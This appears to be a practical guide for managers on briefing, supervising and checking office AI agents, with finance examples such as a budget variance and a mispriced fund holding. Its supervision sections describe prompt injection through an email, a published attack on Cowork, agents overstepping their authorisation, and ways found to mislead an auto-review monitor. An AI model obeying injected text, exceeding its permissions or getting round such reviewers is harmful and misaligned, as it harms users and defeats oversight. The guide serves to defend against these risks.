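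Comparing running times alone is even less informative. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test built around auditors' working papers, agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on tasks estimated to take auditors 2 to 12 hours. According to the paper, the estimates leave out senior review and corrections, so they don't show an equivalent saving.

Experiments that timed people have given mixed results. In 2025, METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, found that across 246 programming tasks, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 per cent, depending on the method. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the tools could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks.

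In an experiment with management consultants, which Lijo also summarises, those with AI were 25 per cent faster on tasks that suited the model. They were also faster on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without AI. Measuring only the time they took would have missed this drop in accuracy.

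Too much trust in the model could explain the second result, though the consultants may also have checked little because little depended on the answer. Lijo tested the effect of trust on AI reviewers, not people. When he told a reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

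Users' own estimates are more favourable. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, the median respondent reported saving nine hours in the past week. Of the 67 who described what had slowed them down, 49 per cent mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 21 per cent writing prompts and steering the agent, and 18 per cent checking. The nine hours don't account for time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so a company can't calculate its total saving by adding up its employees' answers.

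None of these studies timed people using an office agent to produce files, and the two experiments used tools from early 2025 or before. The studies are better evidence that checking and rework can use up the time saved than of how much time is saved today.

### What a brief needs

The context in a brief affects how well a model does the task. GPT-5 did worse on the GDPval benchmark when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42 per cent of their original length on average, and it struggled to work out the missing context.

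People leave a lot out of their first request. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected the requests that three junior researchers made over two weeks to an AI agent that writes research reports. In 176 cases a researcher added information after seeing an answer. The first request lacked limits, such as a period or place, in 45 per cent of these cases, precise terms in 37 per cent, and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent. Three people are too few to give reliable percentages, but the list is a useful reminder of what to include in a brief.

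Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions and gave the edited questions to three research agents. The agents rarely asked for the missing details and instead filled the gaps from what they had learned in training. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so accurate citations don't show that the agent understood the request.

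The table lists what to put in a brief for an office agent.

| Part of the brief | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the file will support | The slides explain the overspend but not whether it will happen again |
| Reader | Who will read the file and what they know | The director gets account codes instead of names |
| Sources and their ranking | Which file to use for which figures, and which one wins if they disagree | The agent uses the 3.25 per cent rate in an old memo instead of the newer 5.25 per cent |
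| Definitions and units | What counts as spending, in which currency and before or after tax | A price in cents goes into the report as rand |
| Tolerances | How closely totals must match and which gaps need an explanation | The agent ignores a $9,000 gap or explains forty trivial ones |
| Format | File types, length, template, working formulas, editable charts | The slide contains a picture of a chart |
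| What must not change | Files, sheets and wording to leave alone | A new chart covers text that was already there |
| Doubts | A request to list assumptions, conflicts and items the agent couldn't match | The agent makes a guess and doesn't mention it |

Managers should be especially careful with vague phrases such as "the latest budget" or "the usual format". *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, found that vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, while an agent given no file name at all is more likely to notice the gap.

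Telling the agent how to check its work can also help. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before finishing. It did so in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15 per cent, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, so a person still had to check the slides. Newer models may need the instruction less.

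A brief can also be too long to be worth writing. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a future study that would compare briefs at several levels of detail by adding up the cost of writing each brief and of generating, checking and reworking the output. Until someone does such a study for office files, a sensible rule is to include a detail if the agent could plausibly get it wrong and the mistake would change the result.

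### A short request plus questions

Some managers prefer to write a two-sentence brief and let the agent ask about the rest. That works only if the agent notices what is missing, asks early enough and uses the answer.

Pu and colleagues tested this by removing details from tasks that required agents to use several software tools. With the full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three tries. It solved 47 per cent without the missing details and 78 per cent when it could ask a simulated user questions, so asking recovered more than half of the loss. We can't infer much about ordinary requests from the size of the drop, because the researchers chose many tasks that agents couldn't solve without the missing detail.

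*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found a larger loss. Leading models passed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks with complete information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

The newest models still don't ask questions often. According to *PersonaCUABench* (2026), on tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, and 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated. Even when a question on these tasks concerned a missing requirement, the agent went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30 per cent), compared with 61 per cent for the same requirements when it worked from the original request.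 Simulated users gave the answers and sometimes contradicted the task, so questions might be more useful when a real manager answers them.

When an agent receives a missing detail also matters, at least for some tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested this by supplying the detail at different points in a run. When the detail was the goal of the task, agents that received it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78 per cent of the time, almost as often as those that had it from the start. Agents that received it halfway through succeeded 44 per cent of the time, little better than the 40 per cent for those that never received it. A missing data source mattered less early in the run, and supplying it still helped up to about the midpoint.

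These figures come from short tasks and small samples. On longer programming tasks, even a very late answer helped, and on tasks in a simulated company, it made no clear difference when the agent was told the goal. But when Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, GPT-5.2 typically asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically asked halfway through. By then an agent may have built half a workbook using the wrong quarter's figures.

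A user can change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and it should not guess, or that the user was a busy executive it should rarely disturb. It asked 266 questions with the first instruction and 124 with the second, and completed more of the work with the first. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78 per cent of cases when users wanted to review the work first and in 16 per cent when users told them to go ahead.

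It is therefore better to write a full brief and invite the agent to ask questions before it starts. The brief covers what the manager already knows, and the questions may turn up something the manager forgot. Good questions are specific. In *AM-Bench* (2026), for example, a model asked which company's transactions to find and where to save them. If the run will start overnight or on a schedule, nobody will be there to answer, so everything has to be in the brief.

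### A weak brief, rewritten

Suppose the finance manager writes, "Can you see why marketing is over?" The request gives no month, source, reader or format, and it takes for granted that marketing really has overspent. A better version might read:

> Please prepare the November 2026 budget variance for marketing. The finance director will use it on Thursday to decide whether to cut December's advertising. She doesn't know our account codes, so use account names. Take actual spending from the attached ledger export and planned spending from the attached budget. Use email and the marketing chat channel only to find the reasons for a gap. If a message and the ledger give different amounts, use the ledger's and list the conflict. Variance means actual minus budget, in whole US dollars, before sales tax. The ledger total for November is $138,000, and your total must match it to the dollar. Then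 move the $4,000 trade-fair deposit to October and show this adjustment on its own line. Explain every account that is more than $1,000 over or under budget. Return one Excel workbook with working formulas, and three slides in the attached template with charts I can edit. Don't change the source files, and don't send anything to anyone. Add a sheet called "Doubts" that lists every ledger line you couldn't match, every assumption you made and every explanation without a written source. If the overspend comes from a mistake in the ledger, such as a duplicate invoice, tell me at the top of your closing message. Before you start, ask me anything that would change the figures. I'm at my desk until noon.

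The manager can check the ledger total in seconds, then use the list of doubts to see where to look next. For December's report, the manager can reuse the brief and change only the attachments, dates, total and exceptions.

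## Setting access and supervising the run

The rewritten brief for the budget variance includes instructions not to change the source files or send anything, but the HANDBOOK.md tests showed that an agent can break a written rule it has been given. Access settings are more dependable. If the agent has only copies of the files and no tool for sending email, it can't overwrite the original budget or email the director, even if it misreads the brief.

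### Unwanted actions

The damage an agent can do depends almost entirely on what it can read and what it is allowed to do, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Anthropic divides an agent's tools into read tools, which fetch content such as the messages in an inbox, and write tools, which change something, for example by deleting a file, creating a calendar invitation or clicking on the screen.

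In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in a web page, file or message for an instruction from its user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of their inbox, and one email contains an instruction to transfer $1,000 to a stranger's account. This kind of attack can succeed only if the agent can both read content from untrusted sources and take a harmful action. An agent with access to a finance manager's mailbox meets the first condition, because anyone can email the manager.

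All three makers warn that their protections can fail. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise malicious instructions and scans untrusted content for them, but says the chances of an attack are "still non-zero". Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". OpenAI said the safeguards in its earlier product, ChatGPT agent, "don't eliminate all risks".

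In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a prompt injection weakness in the newly released Cowork. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the same weakness in Claude Code had become known in October 2025 and that, according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The demonstration did not involve an attack on a customer. It is weak evidence about the current version because Cowork has changed a great deal since then.

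PromptArmor also complained that Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. Anthropic still advises against giving Cowork access to financial documents. Preparing a budget variance requires those documents, so the practical approach is to provide only the files the task needs.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. An agent asked to tidy a folder may delete a file it mistakes for a duplicate. Overwriting is harder to notice. If the agent saves a new workbook under the old one's name, it destroys the earlier figures without deleting a file, so a prompt that appears only before deletions may give no warning.

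To finish a task, an agent may also do more than the user authorised. In the OpenAI study *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) call this overeagerness. They tested for three forms: transferring data the user didn't mean to share, weakening security settings and doing something irreversible. A newer model may not be better at keeping to its limits.

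### What to set before the run

The manager can copy the budget workbook, the ledger export and the slide template into a new folder and give the agent access only to that folder. Anthropic recommends a dedicated folder and backups. After the run, the manager can compare the originals with the agent's versions to see whether any content has disappeared.

Cowork's folder limit doesn't apply to computer use, in which Claude operates the screen. Claude can then open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through any application the user has approved. Links it clicks can also open in applications the user hasn't approved. The agent can build the budget variance workbook and slides with code, so the manager should leave computer use off.

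The instructions attached to a folder also need checking, because Anthropic says Claude can update them on its own during a session. If Claude wrote November's $4,000 deposit into them as a general rule, December's report could be wrong too.

**Connected apps.** The agent needs email and chat messages to explain the overspend. If the manager can find the relevant messages in ten minutes, saving them in the folder avoids connecting the mailbox at all. Otherwise the agent should be able to read the mailbox but not send from it:

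- In Claude Cowork, the manager can set the connector's tool for sending email to "Blocked". The "Always ask" setting is weaker, because a person can still approve the wrong message. It also covers only the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another one.
- In ChatGPT, "Allow read actions" lets the agent read without asking but makes it ask before it changes anything, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. For some apps, a workspace administrator can go further and control what the app can do, separately from when ChatGPT asks.
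- Copilot Cowork works with the user's own Microsoft 365 permissions, so it can reach any file that colleagues have shared with that account, including by mistake. By default it asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams.

An agent that is blocked from sending email can still pass on information by sharing a file, posting in a chat channel or filling in a web form.

An agent's access can continue after the run ends. In ChatGPT, changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the app. ChatGPT also has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. If the agent signed in to a website there, that session may stay active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. After a one-off task, the manager should disconnect the apps and clear the browser's data.

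**Network.** The budget variance task doesn't need the web, so the manager should turn web search off if the product allows it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, considers Cowork's default configuration unsafe. It recommends using read-only connectors and turning web search off unless a task needs it.

Cowork's network settings don't apply to web search, fetching web pages or connectors, including the Chrome connector. Even if someone blocks every site in those settings, the agent may still be able to read web pages. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off web search for the whole organisation. Microsoft says administrators of Copilot Cowork can turn off browsing or limit it to approved sites, and that an audit log records each browser task.

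In ChatGPT workspaces, permissions from a member's ordinary roles add up, so removing access from one role has no effect if another role still grants it. A separate setting, Lockdown Mode, can restrict a capability even when a role allows it.

**Spending.** Microsoft charges for Copilot Cowork by usage and lets administrators set limits per user or per group. On a Claude subscription, each step uses part of the plan's allowance, so it helps to check what remains before a long run. These limits apply to the cost of running the agent, not to any purchases it makes. Microsoft requires the user to approve purchases, and Anthropic recommends approving actions manually when a task involves purchases.

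### The controls compared

The table shows the main controls in the makers' documentation from August to November 2026.

| | ChatGPT Work | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on the user's computer | The desktop app can read and edit files in its workspace | Folders that the user connects through the desktop app | None; it works with OneDrive and other cloud services |
| Default | The desktop app asks before it uses the internet or leaves the workspace | "Manual" on Enterprise plans; "Auto" is becoming the default on other paid plans | Asks before sensitive actions, including sending and writing files |
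| Fewer interruptions | Auto-review, in which a second model answers the agent's requests | "Auto", in which a second check screens most actions | "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation |
| Least protection | "Full access", which lets the agent edit any file on the computer without approval | "Skip", which checks nothing and asks only about tools set to "Always ask" | "Approve All", which accepts every waiting request at once |
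| Deleting files | May ask or refuse, depending on the settings | Asks before permanent deletion, except during computer use | Can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint |

The defaults differ most for connected apps. In Cowork's Auto mode, a tool that the user has set to "Needs approval" runs without asking unless the automated check flags the action as risky. A manager on a Team plan who chooses that setting for the email tool might find that a message has gone out without their approval. The setting requires approval every time only in Manual mode. In Auto mode, a tool set to "Always allow" skips the automated check as well, unless its connector marks it as destructive.

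ChatGPT's desktop app has the more cautious default for local files. OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese version of its permissions page) explains that users must enable auto-review and full access in the settings before they can choose either. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* also found that the safest level was on by default. Even at that level, the agent can edit files in its workspace without asking, which is another reason to put only copies there.

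Microsoft relies most on the user's approval, which its *Application card* calls Copilot Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". The card says approval ensures that the agent takes no irreversible action without explicit consent. Once a user has clicked "Don't ask again", that is true only in a limited sense, because the user consents to later emails without seeing them. The permission ends with the conversation, which limits the damage. Buyers should check these controls in the current product, because Microsoft's documentation predates the general release of Home in November.

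### Ways to supervise a run

People can supervise an agent in several ways, and each leaves different errors uncaught.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | A wrong recipient or an unexpected deletion | Wrong figures in the files, and requests that the person accepts out of habit |
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood goal or a missing source | Problems that appear only once the agent has opened the files |
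| Watching and interrupting | Visits to unexpected files or websites, and work nobody asked for | Quick actions, and mistakes inside a program the agent runs |
| Review by a second model | Many risky transfers, deletions and injected instructions | Wrong figures, and any action the second model doesn't see |
| Checkpoints | Wrong sources, dropped rows and unsuitable drafts | Harmful actions between two stops |

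#### Approving every action

An approval prompt is most useful when it appears rarely and shows what will happen. For example, Copilot Cowork shows a draft email with its recipients and a "Send" button, so a manager can judge the request in seconds. A request to run a program is much harder to judge, even for someone who can read code.

Frequent approval prompts wear people down. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users approved commands without fully understanding them, from fatigue or lack of expertise. Others switched to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocked anything. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that began with "python", and such commands can do almost anything a program can do.

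In their snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the agent took 9,280 within its sandbox, where it needed no permission. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, and answering them all would have taken two hours at ten seconds per request. A second model reviewed the 720 requests instead and refused only seven. If its decisions were correct, a person would have had to review about a hundred acceptable requests for each one worth refusing.

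Anthropic has reported a similar pattern among people, finding that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean they get little practice in refusing.

Approval prompts also don't catch the silent errors described earlier. If an agent leaves twelve ledger lines out of a total, no prompt appears because the agent has taken no risky action. A prompt to save the workbook helps only if the manager recalculates the total before approving.

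#### Approving a plan

In Plan mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work proposes a strategy and waits for the user's approval before it starts. The user makes one decision, at the point when a correction takes the least work. For the budget variance, the manager might notice that the plan compares November with October when the director wants it compared with the budget.

But the agent writes the plan before it has done most of the reading, so it can't plan for, say, a duplicate invoice that it hasn't found yet. A plan also doesn't restrict what the agent is able to do, so the access settings have to. If the plan is only to search the mailbox for explanations but the agent can also send email, it could still write to a supplier and ask.

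#### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic suggests that users look for patterns rather than expect to check every command. Examples include an agent opening files or websites nobody mentioned, or a task growing beyond the request. If the agent starts reading salary files during a marketing variance analysis, a manager can tell something is wrong without understanding its code.

Usage data suggest that people move towards this style with practice. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each action in advance and started to step in when something looked wrong. These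 users were mostly programming, where a failed test often reveals a mistake, so the study doesn't show that a finance manager would notice a wrong account code while the agent was working.

The screen doesn't show everything the agent does. Microsoft noted in its documentation for the Copilot Cowork preview that some background operations, such as running scripts, don't display their individual steps. The budget calculations run in such a script, so a manager who watches the whole run may see "Creating your spreadsheet" and never learn that the script skipped a line.

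Interrupting an agent is simple if the user knows which control to use. Copilot Cowork can pause immediately or after its current step, which is useful for checking intermediate results. Pausing does not recall emails that have already been sent. Users can also send Copilot Cowork a new message while it works. Closing the laptop does not stop a run in Claude's cloud or in ChatGPT's cloud browser, so the user has to stop the task in the product itself.

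#### Review by a second model

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a model to answer some of the approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. The agent doing the task is under pressure to finish, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, and may treat a refusal as one more obstacle. The reviewing model decides only whether a proposed action should go ahead.

OpenAI's auto-review checks each action an agent tries to take outside its sandbox. It approves or refuses the action based on the user's request, the environment, the security policy and the likely harm, and it gives a reason for any refusal. In the snapshot, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times.

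Anthropic's Auto mode reviews each action before it happens, except actions by tools the user has set to "Always allow". If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic says the review can miss risky actions, but doesn't say in its Cowork guidance what share of them it catches.

OpenAI has published catch rates for auto-review. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a test, so Trębacz and colleagues also used synthetic cases:

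- The reviewer refused 99.3 per cent of prompt injection cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the extra misses were not serious, and the researchers often agreed with the reviewer.
- It refused 90.3 per cent of overeagerness cases, in which the agent itself went too far. About one in ten got through.

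The second result matters more for ordinary office work, where an overeager agent is a risk even if nobody is attacking it. But these are OpenAI's own tests of a coding agent from spring 2026, and they don't show how often such cases occur at work. In further testing, OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

The reviewer's 99.1 per cent approval rate on real requests is little evidence of safety. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, so it mainly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what people would allow. If users had approved a bad request, the reviewer would have scored well by approving it too. Trębacz and colleagues also don't report how many of the synthetic cases a person would have caught, so their results don't show whether the model is a better reviewer than a tired manager.

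OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the reviewer evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. In the snapshot, it therefore did not evaluate 93 per cent of the agent's actions. If the original budget is in the agent's workspace, the agent may be able to overwrite it without a review.

The wording of the brief also affects what the reviewer approves. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. "Send it round when you're done" could count as permission to email the whole department, while "Draft an email to the finance director and don't send it" is much less likely to be read as permission to send anything.

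For a task like the budget variance, it is sensible to have a second model review routine steps and a person review anything that leaves the company or can't be undone. In Cowork, this means choosing Auto mode, keeping "Always allow" for tools that can only read, and setting tools that send or share to "Always ask" or "Blocked". Anthropic is still rolling out "Always ask", so some users will have to use Manual mode instead.

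### Checkpoints in a six-hour task

A checkpoint is a planned stop where a person reviews intermediate work before the run continues. Unlike an approval prompt, it comes when the agent has produced work worth judging.

Suppose a finance manager wants a yearly spending review of twelve departments, with a workbook, a report and slides for the board, and the agent will need about six hours. Three pauses for review would cover the decisions that later work depends on.

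| Stop | What the agent shows | What the manager checks |
|---|---|---|
| After it has chosen its sources, about 30 minutes in | A list of files with their dates, and the figures it will take from each | Whether all twelve departments are there and each budget is the final version |
| After it has cleaned the data, about two hours in | Row counts and totals before and after, with a list of every row it removed or changed | Whether the totals match the ledger and the removed rows really were duplicates |
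| Before anything is sent | The finished files and the unsent emails | The files themselves, then the recipients and attachments |

The first stop is early because a wrong source affects everything after it. Suppose the check takes ten minutes, and a wrong source found only at the end wastes two hours of the manager's time. The check is then worth doing if the chance of a wrong source is above one in twelve (10 ÷ 120 minutes). With dozens of exports from twelve departments, the chance could easily be that high. A manager who attaches the only two relevant files can skip this stop.

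At the second stop, the row counts are more useful than the cleaned table. If 12,480 rows went in and 12,431 came out, the manager should ask to see the other 49. They may be duplicate invoices or every refund of the year. Once the agent has turned the rows into department totals and charts, nobody will see that some are missing.

The easiest way to set a checkpoint is to include a sentence such as "Stop here and wait for my reply" in the brief, but the agent may ignore it. Splitting the work into separate runs is more reliable. The first run returns only the list of sources, the second returns only the cleaned data, and the third builds the files from data the manager has approved. This takes a little more effort, but each later run starts from a saved file instead of depending on a summary of hours of earlier work. The manager can also change the agent's access for each run. For example,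 the third run doesn't need access to the mailbox if the second has saved the relevant explanations.

The start time matters if the manager plans to leave the agent working overnight. A run that starts at six in the evening will wait at its first checkpoint until morning. If it starts at four, the manager can approve the sources and probably the cleaned data before going home.

The last stop should actually block the agent, because a sent report is the only result in this example that nobody can take back. It is safest for the agent to draft the emails and a person to send them. If the agent has to send them itself, the brief should include an approval step. Microsoft's sample request for Copilot Cowork, for example, ends with an instruction to "review the email before sending". The manager should then open and approve each message separately instead of using "Approve All".

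## Checking the returned spreadsheet, report or slide deck

When the run ends, the manager has the files and a closing message in which the agent describes them. The message is no proof of what is in the files. In DAYJOB, Finley and colleagues don't let the AI judge accept it as evidence, and they tell the judge to look at the pages as a reader would see them. A person can follow the same rules, in this order:

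1. Confirm that every requested file exists and opens.
2. List which input files the agent used and which it ignored.
3. Test the premise of the request.
4. Check the figures or statements that the decision depends on.
5. Check the rest.

The steps are in this order because the first three take minutes, and a failure there can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the overspend comes from a duplicate invoice, there is no need to proofread three slides about advertising prices.

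### Files, inputs and premise

The manager should open each file in the program the recipient will use, since a preview can hide an empty cell or a broken chart. The budget variance brief specified one workbook with a "Doubts" sheet and three slides in the company's template, so the manager checks that they are all there. If Excel or PowerPoint offers to repair a file, part of it is faulty, and the repair may delete that part.

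A manager may also want to check that the agent changed nothing else. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test that includes office tasks, grades the state of the whole workspace at the end of a run, including whether the agent stayed within the limits of the task. A simpler check is to sort the folder by date modified. If the original budget workbook shows today's date, the agent or someone else has saved over it. OpenAI advises checking the location and sharing settings of a new Google file made from a template before sending it to anyone.

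For the second step, the manager compares the files in the folder with the list of steps from the run to see which files the agent opened. The agent is often right to ignore a file. In DAYJOB's urgent-care task, for example, seven of the nine PDFs were administrative forms. It can also be a mistake to use a file, such as a 2019 site evaluation that comes with a 2026 proposal. Because the agent may open a file without using all of it, the manager also checks that the row counts match. If the ledger export has 412 rows, the workbook should account for all of them.

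The premise is easier to test when the manager writes it as a sentence, such as "Marketing spent more than planned in November." The manager then looks for anything that would make it false, such as an invoice that appears twice, an October bill in the November ledger, or a budget the company has since raised. Sorting the ledger by supplier and amount puts duplicates next to each other. The manager should sort the original export, because the agent may have removed or merged the lines that would reveal the problem.

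### Finding the figures that matter

A figure is decisive if a plausible error in it would change what someone does. Suppose the finance director will cut December's advertising if marketing is more than 10 per cent ($12,000) over its $120,000 budget for November. The ledger shows spending of $138,000. Moving the $4,000 trade-fair deposit to October reduces this to $134,000, which is $14,000 over budget. If the spending figure is still $2,000 too high, correcting it would reverse the decision.

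The manager can therefore start with the budget total, the deposit and every ledger line of $2,000 or more. Smaller lines can still matter if many are wrong in the same direction, but checking the total should reveal that. Fewer figures matter when the result is far from the point where the decision would change. For example, a $2,000 mistake would not change the decision if the overspend were $60,000.

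### Checking a spreadsheet

#### Totals and the size of a gap

A tie-out matches each figure in a deliverable to its source. The manager starts with the totals. The workbook's spending before the deposit adjustment should equal the ledger's $138,000 to the dollar, and planned spending should equal the approved budget. Comparing the totals for each account then catches errors that cancel out in the grand total, such as a software licence the agent filed under travel. The manager still has to check individual lines if the ledger itself doesn't record the right account.

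When two totals differ, the size of the gap often points to the cause.

| Size of the gap | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to one item | The agent left it out or counted it twice | A gap of $3,200 and an invoice for $3,200 |
| Twice one item | Wrong sign | Adding $50,000 of returns instead of subtracting them makes sales $100,000 too high |
| A factor of 100 or 1,000 | Wrong unit | Cents entered as dollars, or thousands as single units |
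| The same percentage on every line in one currency | Wrong exchange rate | The agent used October's rate for November |
| Divisible by nine | Two swapped digits | $5,400 typed as $4,500 |

Dates need a separate check because a wrong date can move an amount into another month without changing the amount. A common mistake is to swap the day and month, reading 3/11 as 11 March when it means 3 November. This can affect only the first twelve days of a month, because there is no 13th month. If a November ledger seems to have almost no entries before the 13th, a day-month swap is the first thing to check for.

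#### Formulas, hidden rows and one changed input

Excel can display formulas instead of results, which makes a typed number in a column of formulas easy to spot. Its "Go To Special" command can select every typed-in value on a sheet. Budget amounts and ledger lines should be typed or pasted in, but totals, variances and percentages should be formulas.

The range each formula covers matters as much as whether the formula is there. Checking the first and last rows of the range takes a few seconds and would catch a total that stops twelve rows before the end of the ledger.

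A total in a spreadsheet may not match the visible rows, because an ordinary sum in Excel includes hidden rows, though some other functions skip them. A filter that the agent left on has the same effect. Excel's Document Inspector lists hidden rows, columns and sheets, and the manager can then unhide and read them, though they may contain only working notes.

Next the manager saves a copy and changes one input. Adding $1,000 to an advertising invoice should raise advertising costs, total spending and the overspend by $1,000 each, and the chart should change too. If the overspend stays at $14,000, either it was typed in as a number or a formula points to the wrong cell. Each change tests only the formulas that depend on that input, so a long financial model needs at least one change for each assumption the recommendation depends on. Even then, the test shows only that the cells are connected,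 not that the starting figures are right.

#### An independent recomputation

To check the result itself, the manager has to work it out independently. For the budget variance, the manager can build a pivot table from the original ledger export to get spending by account in a few minutes. The pivot table has to use the original export because the agent's cleaned sheet would carry over any mistake the agent made in cleaning it.

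Rebuilding a large financial model to check it would take more time than most tasks save, so the manager can instead roughly recompute the result that the decision depends on. If the model shows $2.1 million of interest on a $20 million loan at 5.25 per cent, multiplying the loan by the rate gives $1.05 million a year, so either something is wrong or the model covers two years.

### A share position 100 times too large

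DAYJOB's fund task shows why checking that totals match is not enough. A fund accounting firm is about to deliver its first reports to a new client, the fictional Caldervane Emerging Markets Fund. A colleague asks the agent whether anything should stop the reports from going out. The task's 13 files include the firm's ranking of price sources, price and exchange-rate files, a record of broker quotes, three reports from the accounting system and two emails.

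Staff had typed in ten share prices by hand from Bloomberg screens attached to one of the emails. The screen for a company called Nerovexa shows a price of 261.200 ZAr (South African cents), which is 2.612 rand. The price table in the email lists the currency as ZAR (rand). Someone entered 261.2 rand, so the reports showed a position worth about $260,000 as about $26 million, an overstatement of $25.7 million.

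GPT-5.6 Sol found two other prices that broke the firm's rules on sources. The firm had priced one of them, a Saudi government bond, from Bloomberg's valuation service although another provider, ICE, had supplied a current price. Together the two prices made the fund look $132,000 smaller than it was. The model rightly recommended holding the reports, but it based that recommendation only on those two prices. If a manager had corrected them and sent the reports, the remaining error would have been about 200 times as large as the one corrected.

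Several ordinary checks would have missed it too.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the positions add up to the fund's total? | Yes, because the total includes the wrong position |
| Does shares × price × exchange rate give the reported value? | Yes, because the calculation uses the wrong price correctly |
| Does the entered price match the table in the email? | Yes, because the table has the same mistake |
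| Has the value jumped since the last report? | There is no last report, because the fund is new |
| Does the price match the Bloomberg screen, including the unit? | No: the number is the same, but the screen has ZAr |
| Does it match a price from another source, in the same unit? | No: it is 100 times too high |

The last two checks reveal the error because they trace the price past the email to its source or look outside the files. A reviewer who follows the procedure would probably reach this price early, because sorting the holdings by value puts a $26 million position near the top, and the largest positions are decisive figures in a report on a fund's value. The reviewer must then compare the unit as well as the number, since the number is 261.2 everywhere.

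An odd number may be correct, so it is only a reason to check the source. The price of another holding, Dravena, was correct but could look wrong because the shares had recently split. Under DAYJOB's rubric, an agent fails if it treats the split as a reason to withhold the reports. A reviewer therefore needs to check the problems an agent reports as well as the figures it accepts.

The cause of an error shows where else to look. The firm's staff had typed in all ten prices by hand because nobody had assigned the automatic price feed to the new portfolio. When one of those prices turns out to be wrong, a careful reviewer checks all ten against the screens.

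### Why spot checks miss the worst errors

A random sample of three of the ten hand-typed prices has only a 30 per cent chance of including Nerovexa's, yet many people would check such a list by picking a few prices at random.

A reviewer is less likely to catch an error in a large workbook. If a share q of cells is wrong and the reviewer checks n cells at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 1 per cent of cells wrong and 50 checked, that is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If a sheet has 500 cells and only one is wrong, checking 50 gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to check 475 cells.

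Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't rule out many errors in the rest of the workbook. If 6 per cent of the cells were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. In a workbook with 500 cells, 30 wrong cells would then go unnoticed.

Random checks work well for errors that are common and about equally serious. If an agent has misread 10 per cent of a batch of invoices, a reviewer who checks 50 at random will almost certainly find at least one of the errors. But a random sample is as likely to include a $40 taxi fare as a $26 million holding. Reviewers mostly need to know whether any error is large enough to matter, so it makes more sense to start with the cells where a mistake would do the most damage.

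An agent usually writes one formula and copies it down a column, so a workbook with thousands of cells may have only a few dozen different formulas. Instead of checking every cell, the reviewer can check the first and last cells in each column and any cell in between that breaks the pattern.

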